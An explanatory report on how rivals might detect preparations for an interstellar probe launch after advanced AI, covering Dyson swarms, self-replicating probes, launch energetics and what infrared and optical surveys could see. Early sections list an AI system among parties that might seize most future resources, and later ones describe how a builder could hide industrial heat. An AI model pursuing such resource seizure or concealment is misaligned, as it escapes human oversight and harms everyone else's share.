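# Detecting Preparations for an Interstellar Launch, and Whether Rivals Could Act in Time

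## Why rivals would watch for an interstellar launch

An interstellar launch sends a spacecraft from the solar system towards another star. Five spacecraft are already on paths out of the solar system, but they are slow and cannot stop anywhere. Voyager 1, the fastest, would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Writers on the long-run effects of AI consider a launch of many fast probes that could build new industry wherever they arrived. A state, company or AI system could send such probes if it had first built industry in space on a very large scale. Whoever did this first might hold what the probes reached for a very long time, so rivals would have a reason to look for the preparations and to ask whether they could still act.

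The literature on this question is small, mostly recent essays. These differ on whether rivals should fear the launch itself or the build-up before it, which might already have decided the outcome by the time of launch.

### From advanced AI to industry in space

The problem arises only in a multipolar AI transition, a period in which several states, companies or AI systems hold very advanced AI and none controls the others. If one party dominated the Earth, it could expand into space at its own pace. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, thinks something close to this is fairly likely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

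Advanced AI matters for space mainly because it could cause an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Today an extra factory is of little use without people to staff it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast production could grow without that limit. Binder uses US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to compute the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it also manufactured its own workers. At that rate, physical output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Most of the difference from today's economy is due to reinvestment, since people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and most new investment only replaces worn-out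 equipment.

This calculation assumes AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, which Binder says does not yet exist. It also describes an automated economy at full speed. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time and another two to double again. Other estimates are higher. *The industrial explosion* estimates a tenfold gain from human labour under AI direction within a few years, before robots replace the workers. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week.

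An industry's doubling time, the time it takes to double in size or power, determines how large an advantage a head start gives. If two industries grow at the same rate and one starts *L* years earlier, it is larger by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time in years. In Binder's example, a two-year lead with yearly doubling gives four times the production. With monthly doubling, a one-year lead would give a factor of 2^12, or about 4,000 (a simple calculation, not a published estimate). The ratio stays constant while both industries keep growing at the same rate, and it can become permanent when they run out of new resources. If two parties have divided a finite stock of resources four to one, they end with 80% and 20% of it, and the smaller party has no unclaimed resources left to catch up with.

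The Sun is the largest energy source within reach. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting it. The swarm does not have to surround the Sun to be useful, and its owner could add collectors one at a time. The Sun emits more than a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight, which is about thirty doublings.

Some early steps are modest. According to a 2016 NASA paper that Clark (2026) revisits in *Import AI 480*, a newsletter on AI research, 12 to 41 tonnes of machinery sent to the Moon could seed a robotic industry that would advance over a few decades until it could copy itself. Elon Musk told investors in August 2026 that SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). Both are very far from a Dyson swarm, and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism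 debates*, urges people who discuss such futures to think harder about what building one would take.

### MacAskill's two reasons

One of MacAskill's two reasons for caring how people govern space concerns the solar system. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he points out that nobody owns most of its energy and material, so a country or company with a temporary technological lead could take them and make the lead permanent. The leader might gain a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth. It could then outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone, and according to *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a shorter statement of the same case, it could end up with more power than the rest of the world combined.

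MacAskill's other reason is that choosing who owns the resources outside the solar system means deciding "almost everything that will ever happen". Those are nearly all the resources anyone could ever use, since the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars. This is the reason that makes a first launch important in itself, and it depends on several claims about how settlement would work.

The vehicle would be a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that can use material at its destination to build industry and copies of itself. A launcher would not have to send a probe to every star it wanted, because the first to arrive could build more. Many probes could leave at once, so a short burst of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this case very speculative.

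The owner of a Dyson swarm would also need little of its energy for the launches. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out a plan of this kind in 2013.

A probe is also hard to recall. Suppose one leaves at 99% of the speed of light and its owner orders it to stop a year later. The signal gains only a hundredth of a light year on the probe each year, so it takes 99 years to arrive. If the probe travels at half the speed of light, the signal takes one year. (These, too, are simple calculations, not published figures.) MacAskill imagines that settlers would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, which would leave the owner some control after arrival. A rival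 would have no such control unless it could send orders that the probes accepted, and a second probe of the same speed could never overtake the first.

Even so, arriving first would matter little if latecomers could easily push the first settlers out. MacAskill's case is strongest if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer. The groups that were strongest when settlement began could then hold their share indefinitely under a rule of "finders keepers". Nobody has evidence for this premise, though there are arguments for it. One is that an attacker has to send forces across light years, while the defender has a whole star's energy close at hand.

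### Whether the launch or the build-up decides

Jordan Stone, who also writes on space governance, asks the narrower question of when a single actor could take control of humanity's long-term future. Stone describes three stages of competition. In the first, actors compete for the Earth, which one of them could win with superior AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, they compete for the Sun's energy, which one could capture with a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins that contest either, they compete for the galaxy with interstellar probes. Stone subjectively estimates that the contest for the Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy a negligible share.

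Stone supports the low figure for the galaxy by comparing an actor that sends a craft to Alpha Centauri as early as it can, hoping to build a Dyson swarm there, with one that stays at home and builds a swarm around the Sun. The early launcher has little energy, and if it pushes its craft with lasers, the swarm builder may soon be strong enough to disrupt the beam. Stone thinks it would be extremely difficult to make the journey in much less than a century using rockets. The swarm builder gains the power to send probes to thousands of stars and perhaps to forbid launches by anyone else. If several actors each held a large share of the Sun's energy, Stone doubts that any of them could reach most of the galaxy before the others.

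The energy needed for a launch does not by itself require this order. One kilogram moving at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 1.4 × 10^16 joules, roughly what humanity now uses in twelve minutes (again a calculation, not a published figure). For anyone launching early, it would be harder to build the launch array (the fixed equipment, such as lasers or electromagnetic launchers, that accelerates the probe) and to fit everything needed to slow down and start an industry into a small craft. If very small probes were enough, a launch could come well before a Dyson swarm, and Stone's ranking would be less secure.

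MacAskill and Stone also disagree less than the percentages suggest. Stone asks when one actor could win everything, which a launch among equals probably would not allow. MacAskill is concerned with how the parties come to divide the stars, and a launch could greatly affect that division without giving anyone control of the whole. Stone shares MacAskill's premise about defence, and guesses that an attacker would need at least five times the defender's resources to take a developed star system. If that is right, a party that reached a tenth of the galaxy first could keep it from its rivals permanently, without ruling the rest.

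One critic of Stone's middle stage argues that Earth has so much room for growth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without leaving it, in which case the contest for the Sun adds little. Another agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive but doubts that one would open, since every party with the technology would see the danger and start growing at once. Binder's reasoning also suggests that rivals would not wait, because a country that held back while another automated would soon face a much larger industrial base. Under either objection, one party could still lead on Earth while another leads in space. A November 2026 Forethought podcast discusses whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, at a time when SpaceX might give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity.

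### What this means for a rival

On most versions of the argument, rivals should watch for the build-up of a swarm, not just for departing probes, because the build-up takes time and is the source of the owner's power. By the time the owner launched probes, it could already outproduce everyone else, and stopping the probes would not change that. The launch would matter more if small probes could leave early, or if several parties reached the Sun's energy together and the stars were what remained to divide.

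Watching the build-up is also difficult, because exponential growth looks small until near the end. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) notes that a growing space economy needs only three doublings to go from using an eighth of the solar system's resources to using all of them, so it proposes a "tripwire" at one eighth. At the paper's example growth rate of 3.5% a year, three doublings take about 60 years. At Binder's rate, they take three years. In Stone's example, an actor spends $500 million to start a self-expanding swarm, and a rival notices four years later. The swarm is by then about 80 times larger, so the rival has to spend $40 billion to catch up. These sums depend on Stone's assumptions about growth, but any fast doubling time gives a similar result.

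Whether a rival could do anything useful therefore depends on four questions.

- **Is it visible?** Collectors, factories and launch arrays are physical objects, and all of them give off waste heat, the infrared radiation that any machine must emit as it uses energy. Stone nevertheless thinks that a builder might conceal the early stages for a while.
- **Is it recognisable?** Most of the equipment has a dual use, an innocent purpose as well as the feared one. A lunar factory that makes communications satellites could probably also make solar collectors, and an observer may see the factory clearly without learning what its owner intends.
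- **Is there time?** The warning time runs from the moment when a rival could first recognise the preparations to the first interstellar launch. If the build-up is the real threat, the rival's useful time ends sooner, when the builder has grown too strong to oppose.
- **Can it be stopped?** A rocket on its pad is within reach of weapons that many states already own. An industry spread over thousands of asteroids, and able to replace what it loses, may be beyond the reach of any.

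## Listing what must be built before a launch

Reaching every star in the galaxy takes far more equipment than landing one small probe at the nearest star. The most detailed published plan is on the larger scale. In *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens), Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to show that humanity could one day start to settle every galaxy it can still reach. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, allows any machine that known physics permits and that people might plausibly build. They also assumed that people will eventually copy whatever nature does and automate any task they can perform. They allow a few thousand years for such technology to arrive, so their timetable starts only once the machines exist.

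### Taking Mercury apart

The plan begins on Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Robots lay one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. The panels power mines and mass drivers, electromagnetic catapults that throw material into space, where factories turn it into thin solar collectors. The collectors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam their power back to the mines, which can then throw up more material. This growth loop rests on four main assumptions:

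- A third of the sunlight that falls on a collector reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them into the right orbits.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre. That equals a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider ample. On their assumptions, the last of Mercury leaves the surface after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it leaves in the last four years. The final batches still need five years of processing, so the swarm would be complete after about 36 years.

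*3 stages of competition for the long term future* makes assumptions that imply a doubling time of about eight months: a square kilometre of panels lifts enough material for another square kilometre in under three days, and factories then take five years to process it. Jordan Stone, who has rebuilt the model, describes the five-year processing time as essentially the doubling time. That cannot be right, because growing from one square kilometre to a full sphere takes about 55 doublings, which would last 275 years at that rate. If processing took one year, the doubling time would fall to about ten weeks. (These are calculations from the plan's assumptions, not published figures.) The speed of the factories therefore matters much more than the supply of energy, and Stone thinks that advanced robots might process asteroid material in days or weeks.

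The factories are also the weakest part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg reserve energy for processing, but they do not count the refineries, mass drivers and robots that would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. Because nearly all the mining happens in the last four years and processing takes five, almost all of Mercury would be in the factories at once. Stone similarly objects that the model does not account for refining and infrastructure, and suspects that some scarce input would limit the speed of construction, such as a rare material for onboard computers or argon for ion thrusters. Sandberg has since said that his biggest worry is deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment. Using a modified, unpublished version of the model, Stone estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years.

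The March 2013 preprint of the plan contains everything described above. Readers who compared it with the journal article found that the article cuts the eight pages on the launch phase, including the dismantling of Mercury, to one paragraph.

### Waste heat and lighter swarms

Towards the end of the plan, a large part of the Sun's output would arrive at Mercury, and most of it would turn into heat. A hot surface radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, uses this relationship to calculate that Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate away the Sun's entire output. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 kelvin, and most of the rock and metal in Mercury melts at around 2,000.

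The mines would therefore have to stop expanding once they were as hot as their machinery could bear, after about two decades by the post's estimate. If each joule spent on lifting material produces one joule of heat, as the post assumes, taking Mercury apart would take about 50 years at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000, and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 (recalculated from the post's inputs). The post also describes several ways around the limit, most of them unpromising in its assessment. Pumping the heat into the planet's interior would not help for long, since at full solar power the whole planet would melt within hours.

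This objection rules out the 31-year timetable for a whole planet, but a builder does not need a whole planet to outgrow its rivals. If the surface is at 1,000 kelvin and only a tenth of the power lifts material, which is Armstrong and Sandberg's less generous assumption, the mines could still send up enough material in one year for collectors that supply about 30 million times the power humanity uses today (again a calculation). Growth would be linear from then on.

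Other critics object that no arrangement of mirrors can make sunlight brighter than the surface of the Sun. This is true, and would limit the power mirrors could focus on Mercury to roughly 1/80,000 of the Sun's output. Sandberg replied that the collectors would first convert the light into electricity or microwaves, which their owner could send to one place in any quantity, with some loss on the way. His reply deals with the focusing problem but not with the heat.

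Sandberg also now prefers a different design, made of foils so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up against the Sun's gravity and they do not have to orbit. Such a foil can weigh about a gram per square metre, roughly 4,000 times less than the collectors of 2013. A complete sphere of it at Mercury's distance would weigh about 4 × 10^19 kg, less than 2% of the mass of the asteroid belt. Sandberg concludes that the largest asteroids would provide enough material and that Mercury would not have to be mined. Stone also expects builders to prefer asteroids. They are far apart, so each can radiate its own heat, and their gravity is weak, so lifting material takes little energy. A rival should therefore not assume that the first large mines will be on Mercury.

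### The probes and their launchers

Armstrong and Sandberg distinguish the replicator, the part that copies itself at the destination, from the probe, which is everything the launcher has to accelerate. Their replicator weighs 30 grams, a figure based on comparison with living things. A bacterium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram can copy itself, and a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Stored at the density of DNA, the blueprints and the controlling AI would take up a few grams at most. Their upper limit is a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a 500-tonne replicator that needs 500 years to copy itself.

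The replicator also has to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a rocket for this, and the mass of fuel rises exponentially with the speed to be lost. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)],

where Δv is the change in speed, *u* the effective speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ the mass before braking and *m*₁ the mass that arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at about 4% of the speed of light for a nuclear fission rocket, 8% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. They settle on three designs, all carrying the same 30 grams: a 35-tonne fission probe launched at half the speed of light, a 15-tonne fusion probe at 80%, and a 5-kg antimatter probe at 99%.

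Small errors in these assumptions have large effects. *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, quotes the paper's statement that its most vulnerable assumptions are rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust. If the fission rocket's exhaust were a quarter slower, for example, the probe's mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to about 3,100 tonnes (calculated from the equation above).

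A fixed launcher accelerates the probe, so the probe carries no fuel for acceleration. The launcher could be a laser, a particle beam or a coilgun, which pulls the probe forward with a long row of electromagnets. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of the energy supplied becomes the probe's kinetic energy. The fusion version sends two probes to each of 760 million galaxies, and a complete Dyson swarm could power all the launches in 21,600 seconds, the six hours in their paper's title. The fission version reaches fewer galaxies and takes half an hour. With 500-tonne replicators, these times grow to between 750 and 11,400 years, so the launch time depends heavily on the replicator's mass even with a complete swarm.

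To reach half the speed of light, a probe that can survive 10,000 times Earth's gravity would need a coilgun track with a calculated length of about 140 million kilometres, nearly the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At a million times Earth's gravity, the calculated length is still 1.4 million kilometres, more than three times the distance to the Moon. A laser needs no track, but its beam must stay focused on the probe over the same distance.

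### How small a sufficient programme could be

A rival has to worry about the smallest programme that would work, because it could be finished first. The minimum energy for a launch is the probe's kinetic energy,

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², with γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *m* is the probe's mass, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. At half the speed of light γ is 1.155, and each kilogram carries 1.39 × 10^16 joules. The launcher has to supply twice that if it is 50% efficient. For a 500-tonne probe the total is 1.4 × 10^22 joules, or about 22 years of the world's present energy use. For a 30-gram probe it is 8.3 × 10^14 joules, which the world uses in about 42 seconds and a one-gigawatt power station produces in ten days.

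Neither of these probes can stop, so the table adds Armstrong and Sandberg's braking rockets. The launch masses for the 30-gram replicator are their figures, and those for the 500-tonne replicator are scaled up from them in proportion. The energies were calculated taking world energy use as 6.2 × 10^20 joules a year.

| Replicator and brake, at half light speed | Launch mass | Energy supplied | Equivalent in present world energy use |
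|---|---|---|---|
| 30 g, no brake | 30 g | 8.3 × 10^14 J | 42 seconds |
| 30 g, antimatter | 79 g | 2.2 × 10^15 J, plus the cost of making antimatter | 2 minutes |
| 30 g, fusion | 20 kg | 5.6 × 10^17 J | 8 hours |
| 30 g, fission | 31 tonnes | 8.6 × 10^20 J | 1.4 years |
| 500 t, no brake | 500 tonnes | 1.4 × 10^22 J | 22 years |
| 500 t, fusion | 340,000 tonnes | 9.4 × 10^24 J | 15,000 years |
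| 500 t, fission | 520 million tonnes | 1.4 × 10^28 J | 23 million years |

A heavy replicator that travels fast and brakes with a rocket needs an industry on the scale of a Dyson swarm, mostly because of its speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a 500-tonne replicator with a fission brake has a launch mass of about 6,300 tonnes, and launching it takes about as much energy as the world uses in nine years. An economy a hundred times the size of today's could supply that in about a month. The journey to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star at 4.24 light years, would take 42 years instead of eight and a half. That delay may not matter to a builder that wants only the nearest stars, but in a race across the galaxy, faster probes launched later would overtake the slow ones.

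A craft can also stop without a rocket, but this too is easier for slow craft. A magnetic sail is a large superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. According to *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017), a light craft can stop this way if it travels slowly enough to take around 10,000 years, while stopping a fast one is "exceedingly demanding". *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) estimates that magnetic or electric braking would add a good deal of mass and probably many decades to a mission. It also discusses an older idea of braking the craft by bouncing light from a laser at home between nested sails, which would require optics thousands of kilometres across.

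Braking with the light of the destination star may take the fewest resources. *Picogram-Scale Interstellar Probes via Bioinspired Engineering* (Church, 2022) cites a calculation that the three stars of the Alpha Centauri system could together stop a sail as thin as graphene if it arrived at no more than 4.6% of the speed of light. A 10-gram payload would need a sail that covers 100,000 square metres and weighs 76 grams. If the design scales in proportion, a 30-gram replicator would need a sail of about 230 grams, and the craft would take about 90 years to arrive. The launch would take a trivial amount of energy, but nobody yet knows how to unfold a sail so large and only atoms thick.

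### What laser-launched swarms would already provide

*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a small launch system in some detail. It would send 1,000 laser-pushed sails past Proxima Centauri. Each sail is four metres wide and weighs 3.6 grams, including one gram of payload. A laser would accelerate it at 10,000 times Earth's gravity for about eight minutes, to a fifth of the speed of light. The swarm could leave within a month and would arrive 21 years later. Eubanks and colleagues assume that 300 sails survive to send data home.

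The laser, which follows the design of Breakthrough Starshot, a research programme for gram-scale probes, would stand high in the Chilean desert, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight. Church says the design would transmit up to 200 gigawatts of light from an array 2.7 kilometres across, at a capital cost of $8 billion. Eight minutes at full power would put about 10^14 joules into the beam, of which only about 7% would become the probe's kinetic energy (a calculation). Lasers therefore fall well short of the 50% efficiency assumed above, at least at this speed. A builder could make up the difference with a few more days of stored energy.

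These probes carry no replicator and cannot stop. They would only take pictures as they crossed the Proxima system, so the mission as proposed would not establish a claim there. But the same laser array could launch heavier craft at lower speeds. Eubanks and colleagues use a rule in which speed is inversely proportional to the fourth root of mass, so a 1-kg craft would reach 4.9% of the speed of light and a 100-kg craft 1.5%. By the same rule, the 260-gram craft with the graphene sail could reach nearly 7%, which exceeds the highest speed from which starlight could stop it. In theory, then, a launcher of the size that engineers now propose for science could send a 30-gram replicator to the nearest stars and let it land there, though the optics would have to suit a much larger and thinner sail.

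### Whether a tiny replicator can exist

The case for a small programme therefore depends mostly on the replicator, and nobody has built anything close to it. According to Borgue and Hein, in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), the only self-replicating hardware today assembles itself from ready-made parts. Earlier designs for interstellar replicators weighed hundreds to thousands of tonnes. The probe Borgue and Hein propose would weigh 100 kg, according to Church, but could copy only about 70% of itself. Microchips and other complex electronics would have to come from Earth, and the 100 kg excludes the supply needed for the copies.

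Chips are difficult to leave out, and a chip factory needs very pure materials and precise tools, which depend on other factories. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) concludes that any practically useful replicator would need considerable computing power, sophisticated manufacturing and a whole infrastructure for replication. The replicator's AI would also have to adapt the design to whatever materials the new star system offered.

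Armstrong and Sandberg's main argument is that life shows small replicators are possible. But an acorn grows in soil, with air and liquid water, and produces only more oak trees. The 30-gram replicator would have to start on a bare asteroid and end with an industry that can build launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the asteroid is harsher, but point out that the replicator would have tools an acorn lacks, such as lasers and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. So 30 grams is a reasonable guess about mature technology, but it isn't based on a worked-out design.

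Church takes the biological route much further. The probes would carry engineered microbes instead of machines. Each microbe would weigh between a trillionth and a billionth of a gram, and a billion of them might cost as much to launch as one gram-scale probe. A half-watt laser might be enough for the smallest. Dust would destroy most of them, and Church estimates that 13% would survive the trip. The survivors would have to land somewhere with liquid water and the right chemicals. Even then, they would only grow into a living light source that flashes data back to Earth. Mines and factories would require organisms that can build machines, which Church does not propose.

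If a 30-gram replicator is impossible, a 100-kg one might still be feasible. With a fusion brake and a speed of a tenth of light, it would have a launch mass of about 330 kg and need about as much energy as the world uses in four hours. The launcher would be harder to provide than the energy. The laser proposed for the Proxima swarm could accelerate a 100-kg craft to only 1.5% of the speed of light, so the journey would take about 280 years. A faster trip would need a much more powerful array, probably in space, but still one far smaller than a Dyson swarm.

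Sending very many probes, or heavy ones at high speed, therefore requires planet-scale engineering. Sending one small replicator to a nearby star probably does not, if such a replicator is possible. Either programme would be easier for a builder that already had a large industry, and a builder without one could attempt only the small programme. A rival would see very different preparations for each.

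### An inventory

The table lists the equipment for both programmes. The large one aims at the whole galaxy or beyond, and the small one at a few nearby stars. The locations shown are likely for the designs above, but a builder could choose others.

| Item | Large programme | Small programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Mines** | Large asteroids or Mercury. From about 4 × 10^19 kg for a full swarm of light foils up to the whole of Mercury, 3.3 × 10^23 kg | Existing mines on Earth, perhaps small ones on the Moon. At most thousands of tonnes of special materials |
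| **Power** | Collectors around the Sun, at Mercury's distance or closer. Up to 4 × 10^22 square metres for a complete swarm, though a tiny fraction would power many launches | Power stations and energy storage beside the launcher. Hundreds of gigawatts, for minutes at a time |
| **Factories** | Next to the mines and in orbit around the Sun. They must double as fast as the collectors and would be the largest part of the work | A few specialised plants on Earth for sails, lasers, electronics and the replicator itself |
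| **Launchers** | In open space. Coilguns more than a million kilometres long, or many large laser arrays | One laser array a few kilometres across, on a high desert, on the Moon or in orbit |
| **Probes** | Assembled in space. In the fission version of the 2013 plan, 231 million probes of 35 tonnes each, about eight billion tonnes in all | Assembled anywhere. One to several thousand, each weighing from a few grams to a few hundred kilograms |

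## Working out what would be visible, and to which instruments

Everything in the inventory would give off heat or reflect sunlight, and some of it would also release gas, dust, radio waves or laser light. Whether a rival notices depends on how much of this reaches a telescope, how sensitive the telescope is, and where it points. Two new survey instruments set the present standard. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile measures reflected sunlight, and NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Surveyor, a space telescope still under construction, will measure infrared. Figures below without a named source are simple calculations, not published estimates.

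### Waste heat

In space, a machine can get rid of its waste heat for long only by radiating it. If a source emits a power *P* equally in all directions, the power that crosses each square metre at a distance *d* is

*F* = *P*/(4π*d*²).

At twice the distance, a telescope therefore collects a quarter as much.

The waste heat from an industrial plant in space can be compared with the heat from an asteroid, which absorbs sunlight and radiates the energy as infrared. An asteroid 140 metres across presents a disc of about 15,400 square metres to the Sun. At the Earth's distance, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, so the asteroid intercepts 21 megawatts. If it is dark, it absorbs and re-emits about 20 megawatts. A plant that gives off one gigawatt of heat at a similar temperature is 50 times as bright in infrared, or about as bright as an asteroid a kilometre across, even if the plant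 is much smaller.

NEO Surveyor should detect sources of this kind easily. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-centimetre telescope with two infrared channels, at 4–5.2 and 6–10 micrometres. Its sensitivity is given in microjanskys (µJy), a unit of power per square metre per unit of frequency. The faint limit is 65–120 µJy in the first channel and 110–280 µJy in the second, depending on how much sunlit dust lies in the background.

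The table compares several sources with the second limit. Distances are in astronomical units (au), the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The site in the asteroid belt is 2.7 au from the Sun. NEO Surveyor will not survey the part of the sky opposite the Sun, so it would never observe such a site from less than about 2.06 au away.

| Source | Distance from telescope | Brightness at 8 micrometres |
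|---|---|---|
| 140-metre asteroid near the Earth's orbit | 1 au | 90 µJy |
| 1 GW of heat at 300 kelvin | 1 au | 4,700 µJy |
| 1 GW of heat at 1,000 kelvin | 1 au | 3,000 µJy |
| 1 GW of heat at 300 kelvin, in the asteroid belt | 2.06 au | 1,100 µJy |
| 1 GW of heat at 170 kelvin, in the asteroid belt | 2.06 au | 110 µJy |
| 1 km² of collectors facing the Sun, in the asteroid belt | 2.06 au | 40 µJy |

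A plant at room temperature in the asteroid belt would therefore reach NEO Surveyor's detection limit at 100 to 250 megawatts, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the power that humanity uses today. A field of collectors there would reach it at about three square kilometres. An industry that could threaten anyone would be far larger than either. NEO Surveyor can also stare at one target for up to 20 times as long as usual, which should lower the limit to about 25 µJy and make a field of one square kilometre detectable.

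Solar-powered industry has a weaker heat signature than these numbers suggest. It can radiate only the energy it has intercepted, so a square kilometre of collectors and the factory it powers together emit no more than a square kilometre of dark rock. A telescope would detect them, but they would look like an asteroid. Heat is better evidence of industry when the plant runs on nuclear power or on power beamed from elsewhere, because the site then emits more energy than it absorbs from sunlight.

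NEO Surveyor's two channels give a rough measure of temperature, because a source at 300 kelvin is about 16 times brighter at 8 micrometres than at 4.6, while a source at 1,000 kelvin is slightly brighter at 4.6. Hot machinery would therefore stand out from rock, but modest warming would not. *Visual-band brightnesses of Near Earth Objects* (2024) simulated the natural asteroids that NEO Surveyor should find, and the ratio of infrared to visible brightness varied among them by a factor of about 16. A plant that only doubled an asteroid's heat would not stand out from that natural variation.

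A builder could also hide heat deliberately, by radiating it at a low temperature or aiming it away from the Earth. A gigawatt radiated at 100 kelvin is about 2,000 times fainter at 8 micrometres than a gigawatt radiated at 300 kelvin, but it requires about 90 square kilometres of radiator panel, kept in permanent shade, instead of about one square kilometre. Flat radiators work best edge-on to the Sun, and if their faces point north and south, out of the plane of the planets' orbits, they are nearly edge-on to the Earth as well. An observer near the Earth would then receive little of the factory's heat, though the collectors would still glow.

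No one can run these tests with NEO Surveyor yet. According to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026), engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft in May for a launch no earlier than September 2027. In late October, NASA (2026) reported that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready. NASA has formally committed to being ready for launch by June 2028.

### Reflected sunlight

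Astronomers measure visible brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers are fainter and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. Rubin is designed to detect objects as faint as about magnitude 24.5 in a single red-light image. That is enough to show a dull, dark object about 340 metres across in the middle of the asteroid belt when the Earth passes between it and the Sun. A field of dark collectors that size would intercept only 17 megawatts of sunlight. Rubin can therefore detect smaller installations in the belt than NEO Surveyor can, if their surfaces scatter light.

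Lazio (2026) considers a similar case in *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, where a technosignature is any observable sign of technology. He asks whether astronomers would notice an alien probe about 5 au from the Sun with a fully reflective sail of one square kilometre, and estimates its brightness at about magnitude 19.5. The usual asteroid formula gives about 22 for a matt white disc of that area, but both are well within Rubin's range.

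The brightness of shiny surfaces is harder to predict. A flat mirror that squarely faces the Sun reflects sunlight back towards it, in a cone about 0.2 degrees wide at 2.7 au. The Earth enters that cone only when it crosses the Sun's disc as seen from the mirror, which is rare. Very smooth, dark collectors could therefore be much fainter in visible light than a rock of the same size. They would still absorb sunlight and radiate heat from both faces, so their smoothness would not hide them from an infrared telescope.

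UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) reported at the end of June that Rubin's ten-year survey had officially started. The telescope takes an image about every 40 seconds, covers the southern sky every few nights, and issues up to seven million alerts a night about changes in the sky. In a month and a half of earlier tests, it found more than 11,000 new asteroids. It can also detect objects well beyond the planets. In October, SLAC's *NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory reveals its first dwarf planet candidate* (2026) announced a large object orbiting beyond Pluto.

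### Exhaust, dust, beams and the launch flash

**Rocket exhaust.** The power in a rocket's exhaust is half its thrust multiplied by its exhaust speed. For a very large chemical rocket this is around 100 gigawatts, which is why missile-warning satellites can detect launches from 36,000 kilometres up. An ion engine with one newton of thrust and an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres per second puts only 15 kilowatts into its exhaust. A builder that moved cargo between asteroids with such engines, or threw it with electromagnetic catapults, would produce almost no visible exhaust.

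The movement itself may be easier to notice. Lazio recalls that astronomers had listed 2001 DO47 as a near-Earth asteroid until radar showed its orbit changing abruptly within a week. The object was NASA's Wind spacecraft, which had fired its engines.

Interstellar engines would be far brighter. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites estimates that X-rays from a fusion engine would be detectable from about one light year away, and visible light from an antimatter engine from about 100 light years if the exhaust pointed at the observer. At 5 au, the fusion engine's signal would be about 160 million times stronger than at one light year. But in the plans described above, a fixed launcher accelerates the probe, and the probe lights its engine only to brake at the destination. A rival in the home system would see such an engine only during tests,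 or if the builder used rockets to depart.

**Mining dust.** Fine dust has a large surface area for its weight. Forty tonnes of rock would make a boulder about three metres across, but as grains with a radius of 10 micrometres it would have a total cross-section of a square kilometre. A mine that lost 1% of its rock as fine dust would release that much for every 4,000 tonnes mined, which could make a small asteroid look much larger until the dust dispersed. Lazio expects mining dust to increase both scattered sunlight and emitted heat, but notes that some asteroids shed material naturally, so a dusty asteroid would justify a closer look but little more. A careful builder could also enclose the mine to contain the dust.

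**Leaked power beams.** A transmitter's beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by its width, so laser beams are extremely narrow. Light from an array 2.7 kilometres across, like the one proposed for the Proxima swarm, would spread to little more than 100 metres over one au. An observer outside the beam would see only light scattered by dust, the optics or the target.

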